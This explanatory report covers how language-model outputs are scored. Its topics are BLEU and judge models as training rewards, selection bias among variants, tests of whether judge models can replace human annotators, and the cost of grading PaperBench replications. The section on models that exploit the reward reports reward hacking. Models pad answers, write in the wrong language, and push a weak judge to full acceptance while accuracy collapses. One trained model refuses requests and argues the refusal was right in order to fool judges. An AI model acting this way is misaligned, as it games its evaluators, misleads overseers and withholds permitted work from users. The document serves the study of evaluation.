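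Two co-authors also compared answers from the larger Qwen model trained with BLEU and with the reward model, without knowing which was which. Over 120 requests, one judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good 67.5% of the time and the other 52.5%, counting ties in BLEU's favour. The BLEU-trained model lost 96 of the 240 judgments. At least one annotator called a tie on 57 requests, so it won at most 87. With so few judgments the difference may be chance, and the result fits the benchmark scores, where the BLEU-trained model was slightly behind.

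### Why BLEU could work here

BLEU did badly on casual conversation, where good replies share few words. General requests also have many good answers, but an untrained model often fails in ways that can be detected by counting the words its output shares with a reference. In one example, the larger Qwen model responded to a request for headlines about bio-energy with a programming exercise and a few Korean characters. Any sensible reference shares more words with a real attempt than with that response. A reference also contains names, figures and formatting that a good answer is likely to share.

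BLEU is also harder to cheat than many other word-overlap metrics. Padding an answer lowers its precision, and cutting it short brings the brevity penalty. The reference gets the highest possible score, so a model that maximized BLEU would write good answers. Earlier attempts often failed before reaching that point. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports that rewarding word overlap led earlier models to write text that wasn't fluent. Today's models are fluent before this training begins, and Chang and colleagues trained for only one pass over 5,000 requests.

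The choice of training requests matters a good deal. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 requests, the larger Qwen model averaged 45.3 after training on the hardest requests, 40.7 after training on random ones and 33.4 after training on the easiest, which was slightly below its average without training.

The references matter even more. With the 1,000 hardest requests and references from different sources, the averages were:

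| Source of the references | Average on the four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 45.3 |
| Five sources together | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

Gemini ranked highest of these models on Chatbot Arena, but its references brought almost no improvement. Length is again the likely reason. The references averaged about 670 tokens, while the training setup cut answers off at 512, so almost any extra text would have reduced the brevity penalty, whether or not it improved the answer. Good references therefore need a capable writer and a length that the trained model can match. They needn't be expensive, since Claude's references for all 50,000 requests cost $237, or about half a cent each.

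A later test was less favourable to BLEU. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained on 10,000 random requests with references by GPT-4o mini. On their five benchmarks, the larger Qwen model went from 11.6 to 31.6 with BLEU, 36.3 with supervised fine-tuning and 37.3 with a reward model. They didn't select hard requests, which may explain part of the gap. Their own method, also largely lexical, reached 39.8. It looks only for key words from the reference, in the right order, and runs small programs that check features such as length and formatting. This suggests that BLEU is weaker because it gives filler words as much weight as important ones.

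### Models that exploit the reward

Simpler lexical rewards are easy to exploit. In *MaskSearch*, Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025) rewarded a question-answering model for the share of the reference's words that appeared in its answer. Extra words can never lower that share, so the model padded its answers. The researchers tried penalizing only answers more than eight times as long as the reference, and eventually switched to a judge model. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model rewarded for naming the right emotions learned to list many emotion words.

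Learned metrics have less obvious gaps. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained a translation model with MetricX, used without references, as the only reward. The share of translations in the wrong language rose from 8% to 92%. MetricX scores barely depend on the language of the translation, so a fluent Korean sentence can score well when the request was for Chinese. They fixed this by adding a language check and a score for how well the words of the source and the translation correspond. Similarly, in *MO-GRPO* (2025), training a model to translate into Chinese with ordinary GRPO on translation rewards raised its share of non-Chinese output from 15% to 69%.

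Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used judge models as the reward on school mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The judges didn't see the correct answers. With a judge of 3 billion parameters, the share of a small model's answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that was correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a judge of 1 billion parameters, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. Accuracy didn't fall like this with a judge of 7 billion parameters, but it didn't improve either. Rewarding correct answers directly also left the model at about 33%, so the judge may not be the reason accuracy didn't improve. The weaker judges did cause the large drops, since these didn't occur with the correct-answer reward.

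Good agreement before training doesn't rule this out. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate the scores of a much larger one, gpt-oss-120b. One small judge agreed almost perfectly with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers (Krippendorff's α of 0.88). But models trained with such judges soon got the top score from the small judge they were trained with and very low scores from the large one. Training had led the models to write answers unlike any in the fixed set.

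When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the large judge's scores rose as well. The researchers read 100 of one model's answers and found that it refused the requests and added text arguing the refusal was correct. The same tactic worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the model's output to a Gemini model's about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark. A second judge model is therefore not always an independent check, even if it comes from another company.

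### Choosing among variants with a metric

Even a team that never trains on a metric can be misled if it uses the metric to pick the best of several variants, because the winner's score is usually too high.

Suppose ten variants are equally good, with a true average of μ, and each measured score has an independent random error with standard deviation s. The winner is the variant with the luckiest error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected size of the largest, in units of s, is

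E(largest of 10) = ∫ z × 10 × φ(z) × Φ(z)⁹ dz ≈ 1.54

Here φ is the normal density and Φ(z) the probability that an error is below z. Any of the ten errors can be the largest, and the other nine must then lie below it. As a rough check, a single score stays below μ + 1.5s with probability 0.933. All ten do so with probability 0.933¹⁰, or 0.50, so half the time the best score is at least 1.5s too high. The excess grows slowly with the number of variants:

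| Equally good variants | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56s |
| 5 | 1.16s |
| 10 | 1.54s |
| 20 | 1.87s |
| 100 | 2.51s |

If the clinical-trial team averages judge scores over 100 summaries per variant, and each score is typically off by 2 points, then s is 0.2 and the highest-scoring of ten equally good variants will appear 0.31 points better than it is. With 1,000 summaries per variant, the overestimate falls to 0.10. It is smaller still if the variants share part of their error, for instance because they all summarise the same reports.

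Usually some variants really are better. If their true averages vary as much as the random error does, about half of the winner's apparent lead over the average variant is real. Picking the variant with the highest score is still the best choice, but the team shouldn't publish that score or use it to estimate the improvement.

In Wang's experiments, the largest average gain in accuracy at any checkpoint under the judge rewards was 3.7 points. The standard error of a single measurement was about 3.4 points, and each maximum was taken over 20 to 25 checkpoints. A gain of that size could easily be luck, and Wang didn't count it as an improvement.

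A metric's bias also matters when the metric is used to choose among candidate outputs. To produce reference translations for WMT's 2026 contest, *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) used up to 26 machine translations of each document and kept the one that learned metrics ranked highest. A language identifier flagged 154 of the 3,277 selected translations as being in the wrong language, and only nine of these were false alarms. Of the 198 selected translations meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. No model had trained on the metrics for this purpose, but with so many candidates, some were in the wrong language, and the metrics sometimes ranked those first. More candidates can also make the choice worse. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026), picking the answer that shared the most words with the request gave worse results on two benchmarks as the number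 of candidates grew.

### Checking the winner

The two kinds of error need different fixes. Testing on new prompts corrects for luck, because a variant's luck on the first set doesn't carry over. But if a variant won because it writes long summaries and the judge gives those higher scores, it will win again on new prompts with the same judge. The team therefore needs to check the winner on new prompts with a scorer that wasn't used to train or choose it.

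The second scorer should also be of a different kind. The WMT25 results suggested that metrics related to COMET share its mistakes, and the model that learned to refuse requests fooled judges from two model families. In *Mending the Holes*, MetricX scores were best when the added word-correspondence score had no weight, but spBLEU was highest when that score had a large weight. The researchers relied on spBLEU because they had trained against a neural metric. *SAGA* (2026), which trained models to write grammatical Nordic languages, used one grammar parser as the reward and a second, trained on other data, to detect cheating.

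Someone should also read a random sample of the winner's outputs. If a fault affects a share q of them, the chance of seeing it at least once in n outputs is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. In Kanojia and colleagues' data, about 5% of translations were in the wrong language. A sample of 50 outputs has a more than 90% chance of including a fault that common.

This check costs much less than the first comparison because it covers only the winner and the current version. At the illustrative prices used earlier, a second judge could score both on 1,000 new reports for $20, and people could compare 100 pairs of summaries for $500. With 100 pairs, the winner's share of the preferences has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the comparison can expose a large false gain but not a small one. The new reports also become less useful if the team keeps reusing them. If it tests ten successive winners on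 the same reports and keeps the best, the excess of up to 1.54s returns.

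## Testing whether a judge model may replace human annotators

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a judge model can replace paid raters. At least three people label the same small sample of outputs, and the test compares the judge with each of them in turn. A correlation of 0.6 between the judge and human raters doesn't settle the question, because people don't fully agree with each other either.

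### Leaving out one annotator at a time

The test has five steps:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each output, work out how well that person's label matches the labels of the remaining annotators, and how well the judge's label matches them. For categories, the match is the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same label. For numerical ratings, it depends on how far apart the ratings are.
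2. Subtract the number of outputs on which the judge matches better from the number on which the left-out annotator does, and divide by the number of outputs n. The result is the annotator's lead, D. Outputs on which they match equally well add nothing.
3. Test whether D is reliably smaller than an allowance ε, using t = (D − ε) / (s/√n). Here s is the standard deviation of the single results, which are 1, 0 or −1.
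4. Repeat this for every annotator and correct the p-values for the number of tests.
5. Compute the winning rate, the share of annotators for whom the corrected test succeeds. If it is at least 0.5, the judge passes.

The allowance ε reflects the judge's lower price. With ε = 0.2, the judge can still count as the better deal if an annotator matches the other annotators more closely on up to 20 more outputs per 100 than the judge does. Calderon and colleagues used 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, since experts cost the most.

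The correction is necessary because several tests give a judge several chances to win by luck. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which Calderon and colleagues recommend, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest. It then looks for the largest k for which

k-th p-value ≤ k × 0.05 / (m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m))

The judge wins against the k annotators with the smallest p-values. With three annotators, the limits are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027.

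Suppose three physicians mark 100 trial summaries as accurate or inaccurate. Only two situations affect the result. When all three physicians agree and the judge contradicts them, each physician matches the other two better than the judge does. When one physician disagrees with the other two and the judge sides with the majority, the judge matches those two better than the dissenting physician does. In all other comparisons, the judge and the physician tie.

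Suppose the physicians all agree on 79 summaries, and the judge disagrees with them on 12 of these. Physician A disagrees with the other two on 3 other summaries, B on 6 and C on 12. In each of these three groups, the judge sides with the majority on all but one summary.

| Left-out physician | Physician matches better | Judge matches better | Lead D | p-value, ε = 0.2 | p-value, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
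| A | 12 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| B | 12 | 5 | 0.07 | 0.001 | 0.23 |
| C | 12 | 11 | 0.01 | below 0.001 | 0.032 |

The judge beats all three physicians with ε = 0.2, a winning rate of 1, but none of them with ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.1, the p-value for C is 0.032, which would have counted as a win without the correction but is above all three limits.

The judge in this example agrees with the majority on 85 summaries, and the physicians agree with it on 97, 94 and 88. Each physician's own vote counts toward the majority, which raises their scores slightly. So a judge can pass with a perfect winning rate and still be less accurate than every person it replaces. Passing with ε = 0.2 means the judge isn't much worse than a physician and costs far less. A team should therefore choose ε before it sees the labels and publish it with the result.

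### Where judges passed and failed

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024: two versions each of Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o, and small open models from Llama and Mistral. The open models couldn't process the images in two of the datasets. With a plain prompt, the judges passed in 25 of 56 cases:

| Task | Annotators | ε | Judges that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
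| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | Crowd workers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Sentiment about parts of a restaurant visit | Crowd workers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
| Framing of climate articles | Skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions in photographs | Skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| Quality of prompts | Skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | Experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| Relationship between two words | Crowd workers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
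| Descriptions of abstract shapes | Crowd workers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |
| Comparison of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench) | Experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Ratings of summaries (SummEval) | Experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |

The two tasks on which every judge failed are the ones closest to ordinary model evaluation, and both had the largest allowance. One of them, MT-Bench, is also the benchmark on which GPT-4's agreement with experts made judge models popular. GPT-4o matched the majority label on 68% of the MT-Bench comparisons, while two experts agreed with each other on 66%. The failure may be due more to the data than to the judge. There were only 120 comparisons with about two expert labels each, so leaving one expert out usually left a single noisy label to match. A judge passes this test only if there is enough evidence in its favor, so it can fail simply because there are too few labels.

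On SummEval, most judge models passed the test on expert ratings of coherence and relevance but failed it on fluency and consistency (whether a summary fits its source). A team that summarises clinical trials would care most about consistency, so it should run the test on that rating alone.

The SummEval results also show a weakness in the measure that Calderon and colleagues suggest for ranking judges, the average share of outputs on which the judge matches the other annotators at least as well as the left-out annotator does. Mistral had the highest share of the six judges (0.62) but the lowest correlation with the experts' scores (0.12). GPT-4o had the highest correlation (0.54) and a share of only 0.48. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to unbalanced ratings. If most summaries get similar marks, a judge that gives nearly all of them the usual mark will be close to the experts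 without distinguishing good summaries from bad ones.

### When no one labels everything

The test assumes that the same few people label the whole sample. In crowd work, though, each person may label five outputs and leave. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, drop this requirement. They draw three human labels for each output, replace one of them at random with the judge's label, and compute Krippendorff's α for the all-human panel and for the mixed one. They repeat this on hundreds of random resamples of the outputs. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the resamples,

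α(mixed) + 0.1 × (1 − α(human)) > α(human)

The judge may now lower α by at most a tenth of the disagreement among people, 1 − α. If α among people is 0.60, the judge may lower it to 0.56, and if it is 0.90, only to 0.89. This is stricter than a fixed ε on tasks where people nearly always agree.

Omar and colleagues ran 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%) passed. With each judge's best prompt, the pass rate rose to 47%, but part of the rise is probably luck, because they chose the best of up to five prompts using the same outputs that decided the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. No judge passed on the other four, including Loneliness, where α was 0.90 among human annotators and at most 0.61 when a judge replaced one of them.

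One dataset of small photographs also had known correct labels, so it could be used to check whether the test accepts the right judges. The test accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average annotator, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

A pass is weak evidence when human annotators hardly agree with each other, because the allowance grows with their disagreement. In simulations, a judge that answered at random sometimes passed when human α was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when α is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs had a lower α, between 0.01 and 0.12 for images, video and speech.

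### Biases that a passing judge may have

Both tests measure how often the judge disagrees with human annotators, but not whether the disagreements are concentrated in one system's outputs. Suppose the 100 summaries in the physicians' example come from two variants, 50 from each. If the judge's 12 contradictions are spread evenly between the variants, they have little effect on the comparison. If all 12 are accurate summaries by variant A that the judge rejects, the judge understates A's accuracy by 24 percentage points, even though the winning rate is the same as when they are spread evenly.

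Several known biases can produce such one-sided errors. Judges often favour long answers, as GPT-4o did with the code summaries. They may also favour their own output or related models' output, as the Llama judge in *CUS-QA* perhaps did. In pairwise comparisons, the order of the two outputs also matters. In Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* (2026), a benchmark of research proposals, swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability that a judge gave to one of them by up to 25 percentage points.

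*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes the advice on auditing judges that Google published in October 2026. According to this advice, teams should have the judge score the same output several times and measure how much the scores vary. They should compare its verdicts with those of experts, using a measure that corrects for chance. They should also use several judges, either different models or separate prompts for separate criteria, so that polished formatting doesn't raise the mark for accuracy.

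The correction for chance matters most when nearly all outputs are acceptable. If experts accept 90 of 100 answers, a judge that accepts everything agrees with them 90% of the time and catches no errors at all. Cohen's κ subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0

The other two parts are weaker evidence. A judge that always scores the longer answer higher will do so on every repeat, so stable scores don't rule out bias. Judges can also share a bias, as the two in *EnterpriseClawBench* may have done with visual outputs. Agreement between judges therefore can't replace human labels, though disagreement is a useful warning.

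A team can test for each bias directly. To test for position bias, it can run every comparison in both orders and count how often the preferred output changes. To test for length bias, it can subtract the human rating from the judge's score for each output and see whether the difference grows with the word count. To test whether the judge favours one variant, it can average the same difference for each variant and compare the averages. This last test needs many more labels than a replacement test. If the differences have a standard deviation of about 2 points, each variant needs 100 labelled summaries to bring the standard error of its average down to 0.2.

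### Judging research proposals

Baig and colleagues chose the task of deciding which of two AI safety research proposals is better, which even experts find it hard to agree on. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. The four then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

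Before the discussions, a researcher's preferences matched those of the other pair only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Part of the disagreement came from people misreading a proposal. After the discussions, agreement reached 68% where the researcher reported strong confidence but stayed near chance elsewhere. Baig and colleagues therefore limited the benchmark to the 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence about both.

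The human result of 77% is an estimate, because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. For each proposal, Baig and colleagues drew a score from one of the two researchers who hadn't discussed it with the person whose label they were checking. They counted how often the labelled winner had the higher score, leaving out ties. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. When the two choices are equally common, 77% agreement corresponds to a chance-corrected value of 0.54, but 53% corresponds to only 0.06, so without the filtering a judge would have had almost no human agreement to match.

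The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the labelled winner 60% of the time, and the others all scored within the range expected from guessing. With 92 pairs, a guesser's score has a standard error of 5.2 points. The best of 20 models guessing independently would also average almost 60%, according to the earlier table for model variants. But Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time, so its result is probably not pure luck.

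Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as its 60% overall accuracy, it got only about 4 of the 18 pairs that shared a question right, while guessing would get about 9. The models saw the same instructions as the researchers, which said not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but 42% of the models' explanations for same-question pairs still relied on the question. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points.

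A judge that consistently applies the wrong criterion can do worse than chance. This may help explain why newer models scored near or below chance in the rerun that Sarah Wang published in November 2026. Noise is another possible explanation, since each score on 92 pairs has a margin of error of about 10 points. There is no sign that a newer model is automatically a better judge of proposals.

The comparison also somewhat favours the human researchers. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of the researchers agreed it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked to each other, since the models had no such discussion. A commenter calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either side had enough time to form a considered opinion.

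The result also doesn't mean that models are poor at research in general. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, had models design a series of experiments and scored them by the results rather than by anyone's opinion of the plan. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing time of the best human expert to reach the same score. A team that can measure an outcome like this doesn't need a judge's opinion.

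### How many human labels a check needs

Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 outputs with at least three annotators, and Omar and colleagues found that about 100 outputs were often enough. At $5 a label, 100 outputs with three labels each cost $1,500, a third of the $4,500 check described at the start. These sample sizes come from judges that passed, and a borderline judge needs more. For example, if s is 0.4 and an annotator's lead is 0.05, t reaches −2 after about 28 outputs when ε = 0.2, but only after 256 when ε = 0.1, because the lead is then much closer to the allowance.

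Estimating how closely a judge model agrees with human annotators takes more labels than deciding whether it may replace them. If the correlation is 0.6 on 100 outputs, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.71. With 300 outputs, it still runs from 0.52 to 0.67.

A team can learn more about a judge from the same number of human labels by choosing the outputs carefully. A random sample may happen to contain mostly easy cases, which make the judge look better than it is. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other models to avoid such samples. The judge and the other models score all the outputs, and the program calculates the judge's average agreement with those models. It then draws 20 random samples of the size the team can afford to label, and people label the one on which this agreement is closest to the full-set value. If the judge correlates with the other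 models at 0.70 on the full set, and at 0.58, 0.71 and 0.79 on three samples, people would label the second sample.

Across 15 datasets and four measures of agreement, the method reduced the average error of the estimate by 18.7% compared with random samples. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so this reduction is equivalent to needing about 34% fewer labels for the same error (1 − 0.813²). That is close to the 32.5% saving Unell and colleagues report. In a medical dataset with expert annotators, the method saved up to $1,041.67.

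The clinical-trial team would save about $490 on its 300 labels. Having four extra models score all 10,000 summaries at a cent per score would cost $400, most of that saving. Scoring a random pool of 1,000 and choosing from those would cost $40.

The method relies on the other models to show which samples are unusual. If all the models overlook the same kind of error, a sample with too few such errors will look typical. The estimate can also be biased, a risk that Unell and colleagues accept in return for less random error. When they used the method to decide whether a judge's agreement was above a required minimum, it beat random sampling in 65% of comparisons, compared with 84% when estimating the agreement itself. For a decision with serious consequences, a larger random sample is easier to defend.

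*Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, derived a limit on the number of labels needed to estimate a judge's intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between numerical ratings. It also tested seven ways of choosing which outputs to label, and the largest improvement in precision over random sampling was 41%.

### When a check expires

A test result applies only to the judge, prompt and kind of output tested. Small changes to the prompt can reverse it. Calderon and colleagues added four labelled examples to the prompts and repeated the test on samples of 100 outputs with three annotators. On SummEval, GPT-4o mini's average winning rate rose from 0 to 0.77. On the emotional-support task, the same change lowered GPT-4o's rate from 0.55 to 0.03. A new version of the judge can affect the result as much, and so can a different reasoning setting, as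 Fable 5's results on research proposals suggest. Teams that use a commercial model should fix the exact version if the provider allows it, and record it with the prompt.

When only the judge or its prompt changes, the team can reuse the old human labels. It can run the new judge on the 100 labelled outputs for about a dollar and repeat the test. If the team tries twenty prompts on those outputs, it should check the best one on other labelled outputs that it has set aside.

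When the models under test change, the team needs new labels, because the old ones describe the earlier models' outputs. A judge that could tell an accurate summary from one with an obvious mistake may fail once the mistakes become subtle. A model trained against the judge may also learn to write what the judge overrates, as the models trained with Liu and colleagues' small judges did.

Instead of repeating the full test every month, the clinical-trial team could have three physicians label 20 summaries from each new round, and repeat the test only when the judge contradicts them clearly more often than before. The labels would cost $300 per round at the illustrative price of $5 each. In the physicians' example, the judge contradicted a unanimous panel on 12% of summaries, or two or three in 20. If that rate hadn't changed, a new batch would have six or more contradictions only about 3% of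 the time. The same labels can later help correct the judge's average scores, even if the judge fails the test.

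## Grading replicated research papers: the price of a judge model

A judge call costs a cent or less when the output is a summary or a short answer, but grading a much larger output can cost far more. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) had AI agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Grading one attempt cost about $66 with the judge model they chose and $830 with a stronger one.

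An agent gets the text of a paper and has to write the code for the paper's experiments without looking at the original code. The agent also supplies a script that runs everything. The researchers run that script on a fresh machine to tell reproduced results from numbers the agent typed in.

For each paper, the researchers, who work at OpenAI, wrote a rubric together with one of the paper's authors. The rubric is a tree. At the top is the requirement that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions, and each requirement splits into smaller ones until an expert could check a single item in under 15 minutes. Only these smallest items, the criteria, get a mark, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Every requirement above them gets a weighted average:

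score of a requirement = Σ(weight × score) / Σ(weights), over the items directly below it

If a requirement has two parts with weights 3 and 1 and the submission passes only the first, the requirement scores 0.75. The score at the top of the tree is the replication score.

The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 criteria. Of these, 3,674 test whether the code for some step is correct, 4,076 whether the step ran, and 566 whether the results match the paper's. An average paper has 416 criteria, so at 15 minutes each an expert would need 104 hours. In early trials, experts took tens of hours per paper. But Starace and colleagues assumed 12 hours at $100 an hour for their price comparison. That averages less than two minutes per criterion, so their estimate of $1,200 per paper is probably too low.

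### How the judge works and what it costs

The judge grades each criterion in a separate call. Its prompt contains the paper, the authors' clarifications, some neighbouring criteria and the relevant files from the submission. If the files don't all fit, the judge ranks them by relevance and reads only the top ten. It describes what a correct solution should look like, compares the submission with that and gives a verdict.

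This method is expensive because the prompt for every criterion repeats the paper and much of the code. Grading one submission takes about 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens, or roughly 120,000 input and 4,800 output tokens per criterion.

To compare judge models, the researchers graded attempts at five papers by hand. The table shows each judge's F1 against these grades, averaged over the papers:

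| Judge | Cost per paper | F1, all criteria | Code | Execution | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | $0 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o mini | $8 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| o1-mini | $72 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | $120 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Human experts | $1,200 (assumed) | 1 (by definition) | | | |

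Replacing GPT-4o mini with o3-mini as the judge costs $58 more per paper and raises F1 by 0.24. Replacing o3-mini with o1 costs another $764 per paper and raises F1 by 0.01. Grading a benchmark run of three attempts at each of the 20 papers would cost $3,960 with o3-mini, $49,800 with o1 and $72,000 with experts. Having o1 attempt one paper for 12 hours costs about $400. Grading that attempt with o3-mini would add a sixth to the cost, and grading it with o1 would triple the total.

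Assigning experts an F1 of 1 assumes that they never disagree. In *Idea2Plan* (2025), a later benchmark of research plans, two annotators gave the same answer to 88.4% of yes-or-no rubric questions. If experts disagree about as often when grading replications, o3-mini's F1 of 0.83 is closer to the human level than it appears.

It is less clear how well the figure applies to agents' submissions. The five graded attempts were partial replications, some made by modifying the original authors' code, and most agents got much less right. If o3-mini wrongly passed 17% of unmet criteria in every submission, even a worthless one would score about 17%, but GPT-4o's submissions averaged 4.1%. The judge must therefore wrongly pass a much smaller share of criteria in very poor submissions, partly because a submission without the script automatically fails everything except the code criteria. Because the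 error rate depends on the quality of the submission, the errors don't cancel when a team compares a weak agent with a strong one, and the team would need some hand-graded submissions from both.

### What the code-only variant gives up

Starace and colleagues also offer a cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, which doesn't run the submission and grades only the criteria about code. It needs no GPU, and grading costs $10 per paper. They also expect agents to need only half the time. One round of 20 papers with o1 as the agent would then cost about $4,200 instead of $9,300, mostly because the agent runs would be shorter.

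But the variant doesn't test whether the code works, which is where the agents were weakest. On the full benchmark, o1 scored 43% on the code criteria, 4.5% on execution and 0% on results. The variant also leaves out the criteria that the judge grades best. As the judge, o3-mini had an F1 of 0.94 on results but only 0.72 on code.

For o1, scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48, so scores on one account for less than a quarter of the variation in the other. The correlation is weak partly because the same agent's scores on a paper can vary widely between runs. In one case, o3-mini scored 68%, 54% and 14%. The researchers describe Code-Dev as a preliminary, noisy indication of performance on the full benchmark. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) nevertheless used a small subset of Code-Dev for its main tests, with o3-mini as the judge.

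Judges that only read code can miss basic faults. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), a judge often approved programs with invalid syntax, which can't run. For one model, it approved at least one of 128 attempts on 96% of problems. After the researchers discarded approvals of invalid code, the figure fell to 67%. A syntax check costs almost nothing, so even a team that can't afford to run the submissions should include one.

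### Newer models and prices

The judge models in *PaperBench* date from early 2025 or before, and the prices are from March 2025. Some users have kept the old judge, which makes new scores comparable with earlier ones. In January 2026, the instructions for the UK AI Security Institute's version of the benchmark, in Inspect Evals, still used o3-mini as the judge.

According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, its price list of November 2026, GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. At the published token counts, grading one submission would cost 50 × $0.10 + 2 × $0.50 = $6. It would cost $60 with GPT-6.1 Terra and $600 with GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive of the general models. These estimates assume that the new models use as many tokens as the old ones. A team could test whether Luna grades well enough by running it on the five hand-graded attempts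 for about $30.

Later benchmarks give agreement figures for related tasks, most of which involve much less reading. In *ResearcherBench* (2025), o3-mini graded answers to research questions with an F1 of 0.80 at $0.13 per evaluation. GPT-5 reached 0.937 on the research plans in *Idea2Plan*, though every judge tested there was too lenient. *An Agentic Approach Towards Replication Package Quality Evaluation* (2026) used an agent to check the code and data that researchers publish with their papers. The agent agreed with human graders on 75.4% of criteria, at an average cost of $0.71 per report. It was too strict, since only 57% of the criteria it marked as unmet were actually unmet.

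Rubrics are still useful with better models. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) compared two judges that both ran on GPT-5.5. The judge with a separate rubric for each task matched human rankings of replications better than the judge with the same general prompt for every task.

### Searching for a better judge design

A team can also lower the price by changing the prompt and the answer format. In *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) searched for judges that choose the better of two chatbot answers. They combined seven open models, four temperatures (which set how random the model's wording is) and five answer formats, and showed the judge each pair in one order or in both. They also turned four options on or off: including an example in the prompt, having the judge write its own answer first, having it explain its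 choice, and having it reply in JSON, a structured format. That makes 7 × 4 × 5 × 2 × 2⁴ = 4,480 designs.

Testing all 4,480 designs on all 3,548 human-labelled comparisons would have taken almost 16 million judge calls. The researchers instead tested every design on 400 comparisons, the best 1,200 designs on 1,200 comparisons and the best 400 on all 3,548, which took 4.65 million calls.

In each round, the program compares designs on both price and agreement with people. A design belongs to the top group if no other design is at least as good on both counts and better on at least one. Among the *PaperBench* judges, this rule would exclude GPT-4o and o1-mini from the top group, because o3-mini is cheaper and agrees better with experts. GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and o1 would stay. If the top group is too small to fill the next round, the program sets it aside and finds the top group among the remaining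 designs.

The search cost about $2,100, compared with an estimated $2.2 million for testing each design by how well it ranks 20 chatbots. Salinas and colleagues credit the saving to eliminating designs early and to measuring agreement on single comparisons, which takes fewer calls to separate judges than a ranking does. But by their own figures, these two choices account for only a factor of ten, from 10,000 calls per design to about 1,040. The other factor of a hundred comes from price. The $2.2 million estimate is based on a GPT-4 judge at about 5 cents per call, while the open models cost about a twentieth of a cent per call.

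On 3,000 new comparisons, where ties were a third possible choice, the results were:

| Judge | Same choice as people | Cost per 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.33 | – |
| Longer answer wins | 0.42 | – |
| JudgeLM-7B, fine-tuned for judging | 0.42 | $8.60 |
| Best small design (under 10 billion parameters) | 0.45 | $0.21 |
| Best medium design | 0.47 | $0.48 |
| Best large design | 0.49 | $0.48 |
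| GPT-4o mini with the prompt from Arena-Hard | 0.50 | $1.20 |

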